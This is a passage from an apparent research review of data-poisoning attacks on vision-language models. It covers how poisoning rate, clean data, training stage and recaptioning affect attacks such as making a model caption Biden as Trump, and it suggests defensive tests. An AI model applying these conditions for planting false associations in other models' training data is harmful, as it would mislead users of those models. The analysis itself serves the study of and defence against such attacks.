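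It is unclear whether the attacker needs to maintain the poisoning rate as the training set grows. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images. The success of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%. Neither the poisoning rate nor the number of poisons predicts success by itself, so results from a small fine-tuning set are a poor guide to results from a large one.

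The kind of clean data probably matters too. In the toy example, clean pictures of the original concept with true captions weaken the attack most. Xu and colleagues' 3,500 descriptions presumably cover few photographs of Trump, if any, whereas a large commercial dataset could contain thousands. An obscure subject should be easier to poison because a dataset is likely to contain fewer clean pictures of it.

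Jian and Yang's results fit this idea only in part. Their clean images show everyday scenes, which presumably include both red cars and red traffic lights, but on Qwen3-VL-2B the traffic-light attack worked far better than the car attack, and with less poison. A more direct test would be to add correctly captioned photographs of Trump to the victim's training data, a few at a time, and record how quickly the ASR falls. If a small number were enough to stop a transferred attack, builders could protect the subjects they care about most by adding a few such photographs of each.

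Planting thousands of images is also harder than planting fifty. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for ten everyday subjects and counted how many of the first 100 results for each came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14, depending on the subject. An attacker could spread images over many sites, but could not control which ones a builder collects.

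### The training stage and the text

An attacker who leaves images on the internet does not know which stage of training will use them. Feature matching did far worse in Jian and Yang's preference training than in Xu and colleagues' instruction tuning, although the attacker had the victim's encoder both times. The stage may not be the only cause of the difference, but images prepared for one stage may work poorly in another.

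The attacker also cannot know whether the victim will train on the supplied captions. Both attacks assume so, but a builder might discard them and have another VLM write new ones. If the alteration also works on that VLM, it will caption the poisoned picture of Biden as Trump. The caption then matches the features that the attacker aimed for, and the false link disappears. The attack works only if the captioning model still identifies Biden while the victim's encoder produces features closer to Trump's, so the attacker would need the images to transfer to the encoder but not to the captioning model.

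Further training on the same data does not seem to remove the poison. Jian and Yang trained Qwen3-VL-2B for five epochs with a poison rate of 8%. The identity and traffic-light attacks were strong by the second epoch and remained strong, while the car attack peaked in the second epoch and then declined moderately. Jailbreak images lost their effect as the victim trained for longer. In the poisoning experiments, however, the poisoned pairs were present in every epoch, so the model kept relearning the false link. Commercial models often go through several stages of training with different data, and these experiments do not show whether the poison would survive a later stage of training on clean data.

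The VLM poisoning studies by Xu and colleagues, Jian and Yang, Guo and colleagues, Miao and colleagues, and Liu and Zhang all used open models that the researchers trained or fine-tuned themselves. None tested poisoned images in a commercial model's training data. M-Attack's success on commercial models shows that altered images can change how those models describe a picture, but we can't learn from it how their makers filter, caption or mix training data. Where a company lets customers fine-tune a model on their own images, researchers could test part of the question without planting anything on the internet. Such a test would still leave out the filtering and the large amount of clean data in the company's own training.
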